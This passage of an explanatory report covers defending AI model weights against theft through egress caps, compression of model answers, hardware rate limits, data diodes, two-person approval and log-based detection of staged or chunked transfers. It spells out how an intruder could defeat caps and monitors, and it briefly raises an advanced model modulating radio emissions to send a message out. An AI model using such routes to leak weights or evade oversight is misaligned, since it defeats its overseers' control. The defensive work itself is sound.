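Employees who use the model also receive data from the enclave, even if that data never leaves the company. Google's own developer tools were processing more than 3 trillion tokens a day in May 2026, according to Pichai, up from half a trillion in March. If a tenth of those tokens were output, the output came to 600 GB a day. A count of customers' traffic would miss it.

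Researchers who study the weights need to send out much less data. In RAND's example, a research server outputs 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, or 40 GB for the invented model. If the researchers shared the public service's allowance, which will come to 200 GB a day, an intruder on their server could send out a year's worth of output in under five hours. So the research cluster should have its own, much smaller cap.

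Training, by contrast, can require heavy traffic between sites. Pichai reports that Google can now spread one training run over several sites and more than a million processors. Sites that train a model together have to keep their copies of the weights in step, and the updates they exchange can be about as large as the weights. A cap high enough to allow this traffic would not delay a thief moving the weights from one site to another, so the defender has to treat the connected sites as one enclave and set the limit where data leaves the group.

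Finished models also have to reach the inference servers. Under a cap of 200 GB a day, the 4 TB file would take 20 days to leave the training cluster. Raising the cap for every release could also let a thief send out more data, so it is safer for staff to open a dedicated connection to a known destination for each release and close it afterwards.

### Compressing answers without changing them

Text compresses further than weights do, so the defender can compress answers inside the enclave, decompress them outside, and lower the egress cap. Compression alone doesn't protect the weights, because an intruder who controls the inference servers can bypass it and send pieces of the weights instead.

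Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested how far this can go. Their basic method, arithmetic coding, uses a small language model as a shared predictor. Both sides run the same small model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. The sender then spends few bits on a token that the small model expected and many on a surprising one:

bits for a token = −log₂(probability the small model gave it)

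A token with a probability of 50 percent takes one bit to encode, one with 90 percent takes about 0.15 bits, and one with 0.1 percent takes about 10 bits. The receiver computes the same probabilities, so it can decode the bits into exactly the original text. The small model can be publicly downloadable, so nothing secret has to be kept outside the enclave.

Rinberg and colleagues used Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to compress real conversations between people and chatbots. They calculate the original size at about two bytes per token, and the model compressed the text to 0.18 of that. They then trained adapters for ten topics, such as programming, fiction and business, and using the matching adapter lowered the ratio to 0.09. On a second collection of conversations, the adapters lowered the ratio from 0.17 to 0.10. Standard compression programs reached only 0.36 to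 0.49 on text from that collection.

The site has to choose an adapter for each answer, and both sides must choose the same one. A program that chose from the customer's prompt alone picked the right topic only 55 percent of the time, but the average size was still 0.10. Even a wrong adapter helps, because chatbot answers on different topics have much in common. The choice matters more for code, which shrank to 0.28 without an adapter, 0.20 with a wrong one and 0.10 with the right one, so bad choices would hurt compression more at a site that mostly serves programmers.

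The ratio depends on what customers ask for, so a company would have to measure it on its own traffic. Fiction and role-play compressed to a ratio of 0.05, while general chat compressed only to 0.11. In a small experiment included in Greenblatt's 2024 post, Fabien Roger used models to compress the output of others in the same family to less than one bit per token. The models generating the text always chose the most likely next token, which makes text easier to predict. Greenblatt also suggested training the large model to write more predictably, which might improve compression further but could affect its answers.

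A serious practical weakness of arithmetic coding is that both sides must calculate exactly the same probabilities. Different processors can produce tiny differences, and so can different groupings of requests on the same type of processor. A single mismatch can garble everything after it. Rinberg and colleagues suggest matching the hardware and software on both sides, adding a few correction bits, or restarting the code at intervals so that an error spoils only one block. They still regard reliable operation across machines as an open problem. A site that adopts the method needs spare capacity to resend damaged answers.

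Customers also expect to see an answer as the model writes it, so the provider must send many small messages. An ordinary internet packet carries at least 40 bytes of addressing data, which is more than a short passage of compressed text takes up. To reduce this overhead, Greenblatt proposed combining about ten tokens from each of 128 conversations into one message and replacing the usual addressing with a short code.

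The extra computation seems acceptable. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, so running a 7-billion-parameter predictor alongside a model like it adds roughly 7 percent to the computation inside the enclave and the same amount outside.

### Sending shorter answers

A reworded answer may be enough if it keeps the original meaning. Rinberg and colleagues asked Claude Opus, the largest of the three Anthropic models they used, to solve problems and then rewrite each solution as succinctly as possible while leaving enough to infer the answer. The rewritten text was about a quarter as long but harder to predict, because the rewriting had removed stock phrases that take almost no data to send. The total amount of data to send therefore fell by only about half.

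On competition mathematics, the compression ratio was 0.073 for the original solutions and 0.039 for the rewritten ones. Making ten rewrites and keeping the one that compressed best lowered the ratio to 0.034. These ratios come from Mistral-7B without topic adapters. Adapters might improve them, but Rinberg and colleagues have not combined adapters with rewriting.

Choosing the most compressible version changed the accuracy by only a few percentage points, but Rinberg and colleagues did not measure clarity or completeness. A student who asks for an explanation wants the steps that the rewriting removes. A weaker model outside the enclave could expand the short answer, but the customer would then be reading that model's explanation. Shortening is easier to accept for answers that other software will process, such as code or a number.

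### Ten yes-or-no answers

The most extreme method in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* sends ten bits in place of an answer's full text. A small model outside the enclave, Claude Haiku, drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether a particular step is correct. The large model inside, Opus, replies to each question with one bit, and the small model revises its draft. The questions don't have to cross the boundary because the large model's side can generate the same ones with its own copy of the small model. Opus's answers averaged 164 tokens on a basic programming test and 1,083 on competition mathematics, so the compressed size is between 0.0006 and 0.004 of the original.

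Among problems the large model could solve, the method corrected 23 to 72 percent of the small model's mistakes on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. As a control, Rinberg and colleagues had the small model answer its own questions, which sends no information from the large model.

| Test | Problems | Corrected with its own answers (%) | Corrected with the large model's answers (%) |
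|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 110 | 19.1 | 23.3 |
| Algebra (MATH) | 85 | 28.6 | 27.5 |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28.1 | 37.3 |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 66.7 | 72.2 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 15 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 10.8 | 6.9 |
| Basic programming (MBPP) | 44 | 36.4 | 37.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 206 | 6.5 | 7.9 |

Most of the improvement evidently came from the small model checking its own work. The large model's ten bits added about nine points in geometry and little elsewhere, and the small model did better without them in competition mathematics. The 72 percent figure comes from only 12 problems. The corrected share rose to 51.5 percent in programming and 13.1 percent on Humanity's Last Exam when Opus also wrote the questions, but a real site would have only the small model to write them.

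The large model also had the correct solution when it answered, which it wouldn't have in real use. Even so, the method often failed. Sometimes the small model carefully checked every step of a solution that had started from the wrong idea. With code, it tended to ask about details such as error handling and miss the bug. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small, inconsistent gains. All the tests have answers that a program can check, and nobody knows how well the method would work for advice or an essay.

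A service would have to detect the failures and send those answers as ordinary compressed text. If ten bits were enough for 38 percent of answers and the rest were sent at a compression ratio of 0.10, the average ratio would be a little over 0.06. The method would have to work almost every time to get near the headline ratios.

Rinberg and colleagues imagine a layered service in which the most capable model sends only such short answers to a weaker model, which writes the reply to the customer. They note that this helps only if the theft of the weaker model would be less dangerous.

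### Calculating the cap

The cap follows from three numbers:

cap = text per day × compressed size × allowance for peaks

The invented site can reasonably plan to compress its text to 0.10 of its original size, as Rinberg and colleagues did when they chose the adapter from the prompt alone. This assumes that the company can make both ends agree and that its traffic resembles theirs. The 1 TB of text then becomes 100 GB. Doubling that for busy periods gives a cap of 200 GB a day, or about 18.5 megabits per second. At that rate, a thief using the whole link would need at least 2.5 days to send out the 500 GB copy.

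The next table shows how much of this delay comes from compression. Every row doubles the traffic for peaks.

| Treatment of the text | Traffic per day | Cap per day | Minimum time for 500 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1 TB | 2 TB | 6 hours |
| Small model without adapters (0.18) | 180 GB | 360 GB | 33 hours |
| Adapter chosen from the prompt (0.10) | 100 GB | 200 GB | 2.5 days |
| Answers shortened once (0.039) | 39 GB | 78 GB | 6.4 days |

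If ten yes-or-no answers could replace each reply, at a ratio of 0.004, the cap would be 8 GB a day and the theft would take about two months. This possibility is a reason to continue the research, but companies should not plan on it yet.

Rinberg accepts that customers would notice a thief who used the link's full capacity, but defends the minimum as a backstop that holds whatever the intruder does. The minimum is also easy to check, because the limit can be set with fewer than 200 lines of code or by the capacity of a cable.

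The allowance for peaks deserves as much attention as the compression. If the invented site's customers use 100 GB a day, the other 100 GB is spare, and a thief could use it to take the weights in five days without displacing customer traffic. If the company moves work that can wait into quiet hours and needs an allowance of only 20 percent, the cap falls to 120 GB a day and the spare capacity to 20 GB. A thief would then need 25 days using only the spare capacity, or 4.2 days using the whole link.

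The minimum also depends on how the limit counts time. A steady cap of 18.5 megabits per second gives the full 2.5 days. With a quota of 200 GB that resets at midnight, a thief with a fast connection could send 200 GB just before midnight, 200 GB just after, and the last 100 GB a day later, which cuts the minimum to about one day. A token bucket avoids this reset problem. Its tokens are units of permission to send data, not pieces of text. They build up at a steady rate, and the site can save unused ones up to a fixed maximum and use them in a burst. If the invented site could save up 50 GB, the minimum time would be 2.25 days.

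The cap will need to be revisited as traffic grows. If traffic grew as fast as Google's API recently did, 40 percent in three months, it would fill the hypothetical site's spare capacity in about six months. The company would then have to compress harder, turn customers away or raise the cap, and each increase shortens the minimum time needed to steal the weights. Someone should have to consider the new theft time and approve each increase, because otherwise engineers will raise the limit whenever it causes errors.

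A model with few users is much easier to protect. Rinberg's 20 or so colleagues together received about 5 GB a week from the models they used. With a cap of twice that, stealing 500 GB of uncompressed weights would take almost a year. Restricting the most capable model to a small group of customers allows a lower egress limit and also reduces misuse.

### Several sites and unmetered links

The 2.5-day figure assumes one site with one exit. If the invented company served the model from five such sites, each with its own cap of 200 GB a day, an intruder in all five could send a different fifth of the copy from each. The five caps together would allow 1 TB a day, so the theft would take 12 hours. With ten sites it would take six hours, the same as with one site without compression.

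Rinberg describes an extreme case in which an intruder controls 10,000 servers and each leaks one ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can react. For the 500 GB copy, each server would leak only 50 MB, too little for any workable per-server cap to stop. A company with many sites can't easily route all their traffic through one exit, but it can keep its most valuable model at fewer sites. It can also administer its sites separately, so that an intruder has to break into each one.

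Unmetered links weaken the limit even more. A second connection of 18.5 megabits per second, perhaps one that carries system logs, would halve the minimum time to steal the weights to 30 hours. A forgotten maintenance link of 1 gigabit per second would transfer the 500 GB copy in 67 minutes.

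## Enforcing the limit when servers are compromised

The cap of 200 GB a day protects the invented site only if an intruder can't raise it. The easiest place to set the cap is in software on the inference server, but anyone with administrator rights on that server can switch it off, or leave it on and falsify the traffic count that the operators see. The case for egress limits assumes an intruder with those rights. A cap on the server still catches accidents, such as an engineer copying a large file to the wrong place, but it won't stop such an intruder from stealing the weights.

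The limit therefore has to be enforced on equipment that the intruder doesn't control even after taking over the servers. The options range from a stricter firewall rule to a building with no outside connection, and the stronger ones generally make the servers harder to use.

### Firewall rules and a separate gateway

Many company networks let their machines open connections to almost any outside address. Under a default-deny rule, the firewall drops all outward traffic except to addresses on an approved list, so an intruder can't send the weights directly to an unapproved machine. But the rule doesn't limit volume, so if the intruder has also broken into a partner whose address is approved, the firewall will let terabytes through to it.

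Day to day, the firewall mostly takes up engineers' time. Servers contact many outside addresses to fetch updates and send error reports, and somebody has to approve each address or set up an internal substitute. Engineers in a hurry tend to ask for broad permissions, so somebody also has to prune the list of what is allowed. The defender still has to trust the firewall and everyone who can edit its rules.

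A gateway is a separate machine that every answer must pass through on its way out. It can count the bytes sent by all the servers and enforce the cap on their total. It can also reject messages in the wrong format, but this check is weak and protects the weights less than counting does, because encrypted pieces of the weights and compressed answers both look like random numbers.

A gateway helps only if an intruder who controls the servers can't also take control of the gateway. It must run very little software, accept no logins from the enclave, and have its own administrator accounts, with passwords that aren't used on the servers.

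The service also stops when the gateway breaks, so the company will want a spare. Two gateways that each allow 200 GB a day allow 400 GB together, which halves the minimum time for a theft. Limiting each gateway to 100 GB keeps the total at 200 GB but leaves no room for busy periods when one fails. It is safer to keep the spare unplugged until someone needs it.

### A limit set by the cable

A hardware cap is a connection that physically can't carry data faster than a fixed rate. The hypothetical site needs 18.5 megabits per second, which falls between the standard speeds of Ethernet, the usual wired network in offices and data centres.

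| Connection out of the enclave | Most it can carry per day | Minimum time for 500 GB |
|---|---|---|
| One 10-megabit link | 108 GB | 4.6 days |
| Two 10-megabit links | 216 GB | 2.3 days |
| One 100-megabit link | 1.08 TB | 11 hours |
| One 1-gigabit link | 10.8 TB | 67 minutes |

Two of the slowest links together come close to the planned cap. A single 100-megabit link would run at more than five times the cap, so the company would need software to slow it down.

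The component that limits the transfer rate must be incapable of running faster. Many network ports support several speeds, so whoever controls a port set to 10 megabits per second can switch it to a faster one.

A company can't quickly adjust a limit set by hardware. When traffic outgrows the link, customers wait while a technician installs another one. But an intruder with a stolen administrator password can't raise the cap either. The defender still has to trust the people who can reach the cabling, and the accuracy of the network plan, which shows no other route out.

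### One-way links and air gaps

A data diode passes data in one direction only. A common design has only a light source at the sending end and only a detector at the receiving end. When the diode points into the enclave, requests can enter but nothing can leave by that path, no matter which servers an intruder controls. When it points outwards, outsiders can't send commands in through it, but data can still leave at the full speed of the link, so it needs a rate cap. A public service has to receive requests and send answers, so diodes can't replace the cap.

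Diodes can make a low cap easier to work under. If the hypothetical site took in 20 times as much data as it sent back, the ratio among Rinberg's colleagues, it would receive 20 TB a day. That requires about 1.85 gigabits per second, 100 times the speed of its exit. On an ordinary connection, the servers also send acknowledgements for the data they receive. If they return one 40-byte acknowledgement for every two full-sized packets, 20 TB of requests produces about 270 GB of acknowledgements a day, more than the entire cap. An inward diode eliminates these acknowledgements, which leaves the exit free for answers.

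With a one-way device, the sender never learns whether the data arrived, so it has to send everything more than once or add spare data that lets the receiver repair errors. This matters for answers compressed with arithmetic coding, because one error can garble the rest of the text. Most software also expects replies, so the company has to write or buy programs that work without them. It also has to trust that the device has no return path. A one-way rule in ordinary network software doesn't give the same assurance, because an intruder may be able to change it.

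An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside. This prevents a remote thief from sending the weights out, but it also prevents customers from reaching a public service. An air gap therefore suits training clusters, backups and models that a company uses only internally. Staff have to carry data in and out on disks, so the defender must trust both the staff and the disks. The defender must also make sure that no equipment contains a working radio.

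### The SL5 Standard

The most detailed published design comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It is designed to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

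Their design has two boundaries. The outer one surrounds the SL5 Network, where the company trains and uses its most sensitive models. This network has no connection to any outside network, but it can span several cities over encrypted links. The inner boundary surrounds each weight enclave within the network. Each enclave has to fit within one facility, and companies may not connect two enclaves directly over a network.

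Only programs that staff have tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding there. A researcher who wants to examine the model's inner workings must therefore have each new program tested and signed before it can run on the weights. Experiments that AI models write and run take place outside the enclaves, on machines with few privileges.

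Traffic leaving an enclave passes through a hardware rate limit, which has to prevent theft even when nobody detects the attempt. Thiergart and colleagues don't give a figure for the limit, but say each company should calculate its own from the size of the model and how long it wants to hold off a thief. They also say the model must be substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If it isn't, the company needs other controls.

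The invented site doesn't meet that condition, since even its compressed answers, at 100 GB a day, add up to about nine times the size of its weights in a year. But the draft is meant for a different kind of site. The SL5 Network has no systems that the public can reach, and the main intended user is a company whose best model does AI research internally, where it may be worth more than it would earn from customers. A company could run such a model under this design and sell access to a less dangerous one from an ordinary data centre.

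Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to keep the limit low. The company can put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, remove the model's reasoning from its answers, or send out combined results instead of raw data. The strongest model could also send out only an experiment's plan, which weaker models outside the enclave would carry out.

Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. This is hardest on companies that train one model at several sites, because the sites exchange updates about as large as the weights. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rule may make such training infeasible. They suggest one speculative alternative, which is to have couriers carry the updates between sites once a day. For the invented model, a daily delivery of 4 TB would average 370 megabits per second, 20 times the speed of the site's exit. The courier's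 route would then be by far the fastest way out of the enclave, so it would need the strictest controls.

The draft requires companies to place two encryption devices from different suppliers in series on each encrypted link between facilities, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues are still unsure whether that is enough against a state.

They also consider signals that bypass the network. Computers give off faint radio emissions. A state could pick these up, and an advanced model might conceivably alter them to send a message. The racks in an enclave therefore need shielding that cuts these emissions by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their power.

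### RAND's secure inference data centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a data center that only runs finished models and returns their answers. Its designers would divide the system into strictly separated parts and use data diodes to control which way data flows. They would also verify the rules for exchanges between the parts with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a design meets its specification. The aim is to protect the weights, the algorithms and the users' data at SL5.

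The building has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND acknowledges that these constraints make it unsuitable for most purposes, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) arrived at a similarly restricted design for an AI data centre intended to withstand attacks by a state. Comer works at RAND, and Young is a consultant. They listed the steps that the data centre had to perform, aggressively cut the unnecessary ones and then worked out what each remaining part must never do. Their design has fixed software, no networking, few people on site and a service that is available only intermittently, for users who can wait.

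Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside", yet the operator of a public chatbot has little other choice. Their design could work for an analyst who submits a batch of documents in the evening, but not for a customer waiting for a chatbot to reply.

RAND says companies could build its proposed secure data centres today with proven technology, although in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Both judgements could be correct, because the proposed data centres do much less than an AI company's normal systems. But RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the first claim still needs a practical test.

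### RAND's framework for SL3

Most companies will have to meet a less demanding standard first. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) contains 262 security controls against organised criminals and insiders. These address 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND expects companies to be able to phase in the controls within six to 12 months.

RAND adapted the controls from a general catalogue published by NIST, the US standards agency. The catalogue's entry on outward traffic, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and to test its defences at intervals of its choosing. The suggested techniques include watching for unusual traffic, using DLP software and disconnecting unneeded links. They don't include a cap on volume, so Thiergart and colleagues had to add the hardware limit to this entry for SL5.

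So a company could follow the catalogue's wording and still have a gigabit link out of the enclave. Anyone who assesses a company against such a framework should ask separately how much data can leave the enclave in a day and which device enforces the limit. For research servers at SL3, RAND's 2024 suggestion of 1 percent of the size of the weights per year is a concrete starting point.

### Legitimate transfers that exceed the cap

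Every AI company has good reasons to move very large files, and an exception for just one of them can make the cap ineffective. The table lists the invented company's main reasons.

| Transfer | Difficulty under a cap of 200 GB a day | Possible arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Copies saved during training (checkpoints) | Each takes at least 20 days to send | Keep the storage inside the training enclave |
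| Backups | A full copy takes 20 days | Carry an encrypted disk to a second secure site |
| Copies to other sites | Every new model means 4 TB per site | Approve each release and use a separate, temporary path |
| Logs | A record of every answer takes another 100 GB a day, all the room left for peaks | Record the answers outside, after they have crossed |
| Deployment at a cloud partner | The partner's network has its own exits | Require an enclave and a cap there too |

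Engineers should solve such problems with exceptions that each cover one named file, going to one destination, with a maximum size and an expiry time. The gateway can then close the path when the transfer ends. If they permanently exempted a server or an address for a weekly 4 TB backup, the exemption would add an average of 571 GB a day, almost three times the cap, and a thief who could use it would get the entire 500 GB copy out in a single backup.

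Logs need particular attention because operators rarely think of them as a way for data to leave. Full records of customers' prompts would be much larger than records of the answers, but the company can record the prompts before they enter the enclave, since they arrive from outside.

When a customer runs the model on its own premises, the developer can't count on an egress limit, because the customer controls the network exit. The developer has to rely on encryption and protected hardware instead. In a reference design by the chip maker NVIDIA, the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights, while the customer decides which data enters and where the answers go. This is attractive to a bank or a hospital that wants to keep its records on its own systems.

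### Two-person approval and separately held keys

If every exception needs two-person approval, also called dual authorization, neither a single employee nor an intruder with one employee's stolen password can release the weights. Thiergart and colleagues require it for sensitive operations on the models and their keys. At least one approver must be a custodian, a staff member who has passed the strictest vetting. The NIST catalogue also advises companies to consider rotating the approvers, so that the same two people don't have a lasting opportunity to collude.

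The system has to enforce the rule technically, because an intruder can ignore a written policy. One method is to split an encryption key into two shares held by different people. A program generates a random number as long as the key and gives it to the first person. It then adds that number to the key, drops any overflow, and gives the result to the second person. Neither share alone reveals anything about the key, but subtracting the first from the second recovers it.

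Requiring two approvals can still fail if both approvers rely on the same compromised screen. The screen might show a routine backup while the system prepares to send something else. Each approver should check the file, the size and the destination on a separate device, and the gateway should allow only a transfer that matches what they approved. Approvers who see dozens of requests a day will probably stop reading them, which is another reason to keep exceptions rare.

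The rule should apply to raising the cap and opening new paths, but not to closing paths. An employee who suspects a theft should be able to cut the connection without anyone else's approval.

Encryption protects a large transfer only if the key travels separately, because anyone who gets both the encrypted disk and the key can read the data. The sending site can encrypt the file so that only hardware at the receiving site can decrypt it. Before anyone releases the key, the sender verifies that hardware through a process called attestation. The chip uses a secret built in by its manufacturer to sign a record of the software it started with, and the sender compares that record with the approved version.

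The same approach can protect the weights while a server is using them. In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, the processors that run the model decrypt data only inside the chip and encrypt it again before the rest of the server can reach it. An intruder who controls the server's operating system would find only encrypted weights. Anthropic has described a similar system, confidential inference, as part of its effort to secure its models.

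Available hardware can't yet fully provide this isolation. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell processors still depend on a protected area of the server's main processor for part of it, and that manufacturers don't promise protection against physical attacks on the chip. Current products also can't stop an intruder from combining several permitted operations to leak data. Until manufacturers close these gaps, the egress limit has to protect the weights even if the encryption fails.

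### Copies that leave by hand

A network cap does not stop someone from carrying weights out on a disk, and 500 GB fits easily on a drive the size of a matchbox. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that AI companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though this will probably become less common. Once a researcher takes home a laptop with a copy of the weights, the enclave can't protect that copy.

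The defences here are doors, guards and vetting. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is in a protected area, and continuous escorts for visitors. Entrances have two interlocking doors so nobody can slip in behind an employee. A company that has already capped its network tightly may gain more security by spending money on these measures than by lowering the cap further.

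### What developers report having

Anthropic has made the most specific public statements about egress limits. According to its May 2025 announcement, the company can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. It expects its preliminary limits to become low enough to make an undetected theft very difficult. In the same announcement, it listed two-person authorization for access to the weights. Anthropic still listed the egress limits in its February 2026 Risk Report.

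OpenAI said in 2024 that its research environment allowed outward traffic only to approved internet destinations, and that access to stored weights required approval from more than one person. The traffic rule is default-deny, and it restricts where data can go but not how much can leave. In 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended RAND security levels, from SL2 to SL4, for models that reach certain capabilities. Outsiders can learn the target from this recommendation, but not which controls are in place.

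On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported a less favourable assessment. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Reuters could not independently verify the report. As newmoney's *Financial Times* points out, the rating is an estimate of how well the companies would withstand an attack, not a finding that anyone has stolen their models.

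One named expert, former White House official Brianna Rosen, supported the assessment. Rosen, who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). She said improvement would require isolating systems from outside networks and restricting employees' access, which could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the government should require the companies to do more.

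Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claimed to be safe from states. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic called for more investment against state-backed attackers and said that protecting the most powerful models is a matter of national security that needs cooperation with government. OpenAI replied that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. According to Free Press Journal, Anthropic had already written in its August 2026 risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and that no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

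Anthropic recommends a higher security level for the industry than its own reported rating. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's 2026 policy names SL4 as the level developers generally should reach. Progress has also been slower than RAND thought possible. In May 2024, RAND listed several urgent measures, including keeping fewer copies of the weights and better protecting the interfaces through which they might leave. It found that none was in wide use, but that companies could introduce all of them within a year.

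An outsider can't learn much about a company's egress limit from an overall SL3 rating. A company might miss SL3 because it vets its staff poorly, yet still have a strict hardware cap. Another might pass on most controls but rely on a software limit that any administrator can change. To judge the limit, an outsider would need to know the daily cap, what device enforces it, who can raise it, and which exceptions are in force.

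## Detecting staging, splitting and slow transfer

With a cap of 200 GB a day, a thief would need at least 2.5 days to send out the invented company's 500 GB copy, or five days using only the spare capacity. The delay helps only if somebody notices the theft and cuts the connection in time. *Prevent data exfiltration*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), distinguishes controls that block traffic from controls that only observe it. AWS would block only activity that is very probably harmful, because blocking the wrong traffic interrupts legitimate work. Observation doesn't cause such interruptions and can cover the whole network.

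Security teams often describe intrusions using labels from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' behaviour that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. Four of the labels fit a theft of weights. Data Staged covers staging, and Archive Collected Data covers compressing or encrypting what the intruder has gathered. Data Transfer Size Limits covers sending data in fixed-size pieces, and Scheduled Transfer covers sending it at set times or intervals. Defenders have to look for staging in the logs because, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Staged* (2017), preventive controls can't easily stop an activity that relies on ordinary functions such as copying files.

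| Signal | Label | Logs that show it | Legitimate work that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk reads of weight files | Data Staged | Storage access log, file-audit log | Servers loading the model, backups |
| Unexplained storage use | Data Staged | File-creation log, disk-usage records | Training checkpoints, caches, crash files |
| Computing load from compression | Archive Collected Data | Log of started programs, job scheduler, processor-use records | Engineers quantizing a model, compressed backups |
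| Transfers between internal machines | Data Staged | Internal flow records, shared-folder log | Copying a model to new servers, servers sharing the work on one answer |
| Outward flows | Data Transfer Size Limits, Scheduled Transfer | Flow records at the gateway or firewall | Customers' answers, nightly backups, error reports |

### Signals inside the network

An inference server reads the full 4 TB file whenever it loads the model, so a full read isn't suspicious in itself. The defender can compare the number of full reads with the number of loads. If 12 groups of servers restarted this week and each group loads one copy, the storage log should show 12 full reads, or 48 TB, and any additional full read would need an explanation.

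MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection of Data Staging Prior to Exfiltration* (2025) lists the logs to use for detecting staging on Windows, Linux and macOS, in cloud storage and on hypervisors, which are programs that run several virtual machines on one computer. Cloud-storage and hypervisor logs matter because a server's own logs can miss a copy made through the hypervisor or storage system. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the annual review by Google's incident-response business, describes intruders who cloned virtual disks directly from the storage layer and never logged in to the machines whose data they took. File logs also don't cover weights already in a server's memory, so the defender needs a log of every program that starts on that server. In an enclave that runs only signed programs, the start of any other program justifies an alarm.

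Unexplained storage use is easier to see on an inference site than on a training cluster, because an inference site writes little to disk apart from an occasional new model, while a training cluster routinely saves checkpoints of several terabytes. On a 10-petabyte (10,000 TB) storage system, a 500 GB copy takes up 0.005 percent of the space, too little to trigger an alarm on total disk use. An inventory that records a named owner, an expected size and a deletion date for every large directory works better, because a 500 GB directory with no owner stands out however much space is free.

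Crash files will cause some of the false alarms. When a server fails, it may write the contents of its memory to disk so that engineers can find the fault, and on an inference server that memory includes the weights. These alarms don't indicate theft, but they are still useful because they alert the company to an extra copy of the model that it should delete.

Compression adds to processor use, which the defender can monitor. On an inference server, computation rises with the number of tokens the server reads and writes. If the processors do a tenth more work per token than they did last week, with the same model and software, another program may be running. The defender has to allow for changes in what customers ask, since a long prompt takes more computation than a short one. A power meter outside the server provides a useful check, because an intruder who can falsify the server's own records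 can't alter the meter's reading.

This signal is much weaker on a research cluster, where engineers quantize models as part of their job. The job scheduler records which account requested the processors, and the defender can check whether anyone assigned the work as part of a project. This check requires someone who knows the projects, and it will probably happen only when another signal points to the same machine.

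Flow records show transfers between internal machines. Each record lists the source, destination, time and number of bytes, but not the content. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection of Remote Data Staging Prior to Exfiltration* (2025) describes a rule that connects files arriving from another machine with a program then writing them to a local folder. Volume alone is weak evidence of staging, because servers that jointly run one model constantly exchange intermediate results, which can far exceed the size of the weights.

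The defender can learn more from the direction of a transfer. On an inference site, weights travel from storage to the servers, so a flow of several hundred gigabytes from a server back to storage has few innocent explanations. The defender can also list which machines normally communicate. Fifty machines can form 2,450 one-way pairs, but a well-segmented site may use only a few hundred of them. If a pair that has never exchanged data suddenly moves 50 GB, the transfer is worth investigating regardless of that day's total traffic.

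Such comparisons with normal behaviour are replacing lists of known malicious addresses and programs. Kutscher (2026), who heads Mandiant's consulting business, recommends this change in *M-Trends 2026* because attackers replace their equipment and software so quickly that the lists go out of date. Kutscher particularly recommends flagging unusual bulk operations. A company has to know its normal traffic first, and it can reuse the measurements it took to calculate the cap.

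### Traffic that leaves the enclave

Once data reaches the boundary, the gateway can count it on equipment the intruder doesn't control. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Transfer Size Limits* (2017) explains that intruders may split a file so that no single transfer is large enough to trigger an alarm. The matching ATT&CK detection entry, *Detection Strategy for Data Transfer Size Limits and Chunked Exfiltration* (2025), describes how to detect a program that repeatedly sends similar amounts of data at regular intervals. This method uses flow records and the log of new connections, and it requires a list of the programs that normally connect to outside systems.

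MITRE ATT&CK's *Scheduled Transfer* (2017) notes that intruders may also schedule transfers for a fixed hour to blend in with normal activity. Nightly backups follow the same pattern, so MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for Scheduled Transfer and Recurrent Exfiltration Patterns* (2025) lets the defender exclude approved backup servers and the programs that normally start such jobs. Excluding a destination removes many false alarms but leaves that destination unwatched. The company can instead approve the destination and set an alarm for when the nightly volume exceeds a limit. If the backup normally sends 20 GB a night, an alarm at 30 GB takes almost none of the analysts' time.

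The *Scheduled Transfer* entry in D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, links recurring transfers to an analysis that compares each machine's downloads with its uploads. Counting by machine makes small changes visible. Suppose the invented site has 100 inference servers that each send out 1 GB of compressed answers a day. If one of them starts to send 6 GB, the site's total rises from 100 GB to 105 GB, which could be a busy day, but that server's own total is six times its normal level.

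The counts have to include every route. AWS points out that on its cloud, lookups that turn a website's name into an address can bypass the network firewall. The firewall's records don't include these lookups, so the company needs a separate log and filter for them. Blocked attempts also deserve investigation, because something inside the network tried to send data where it shouldn't.

### How data-loss prevention recognises content

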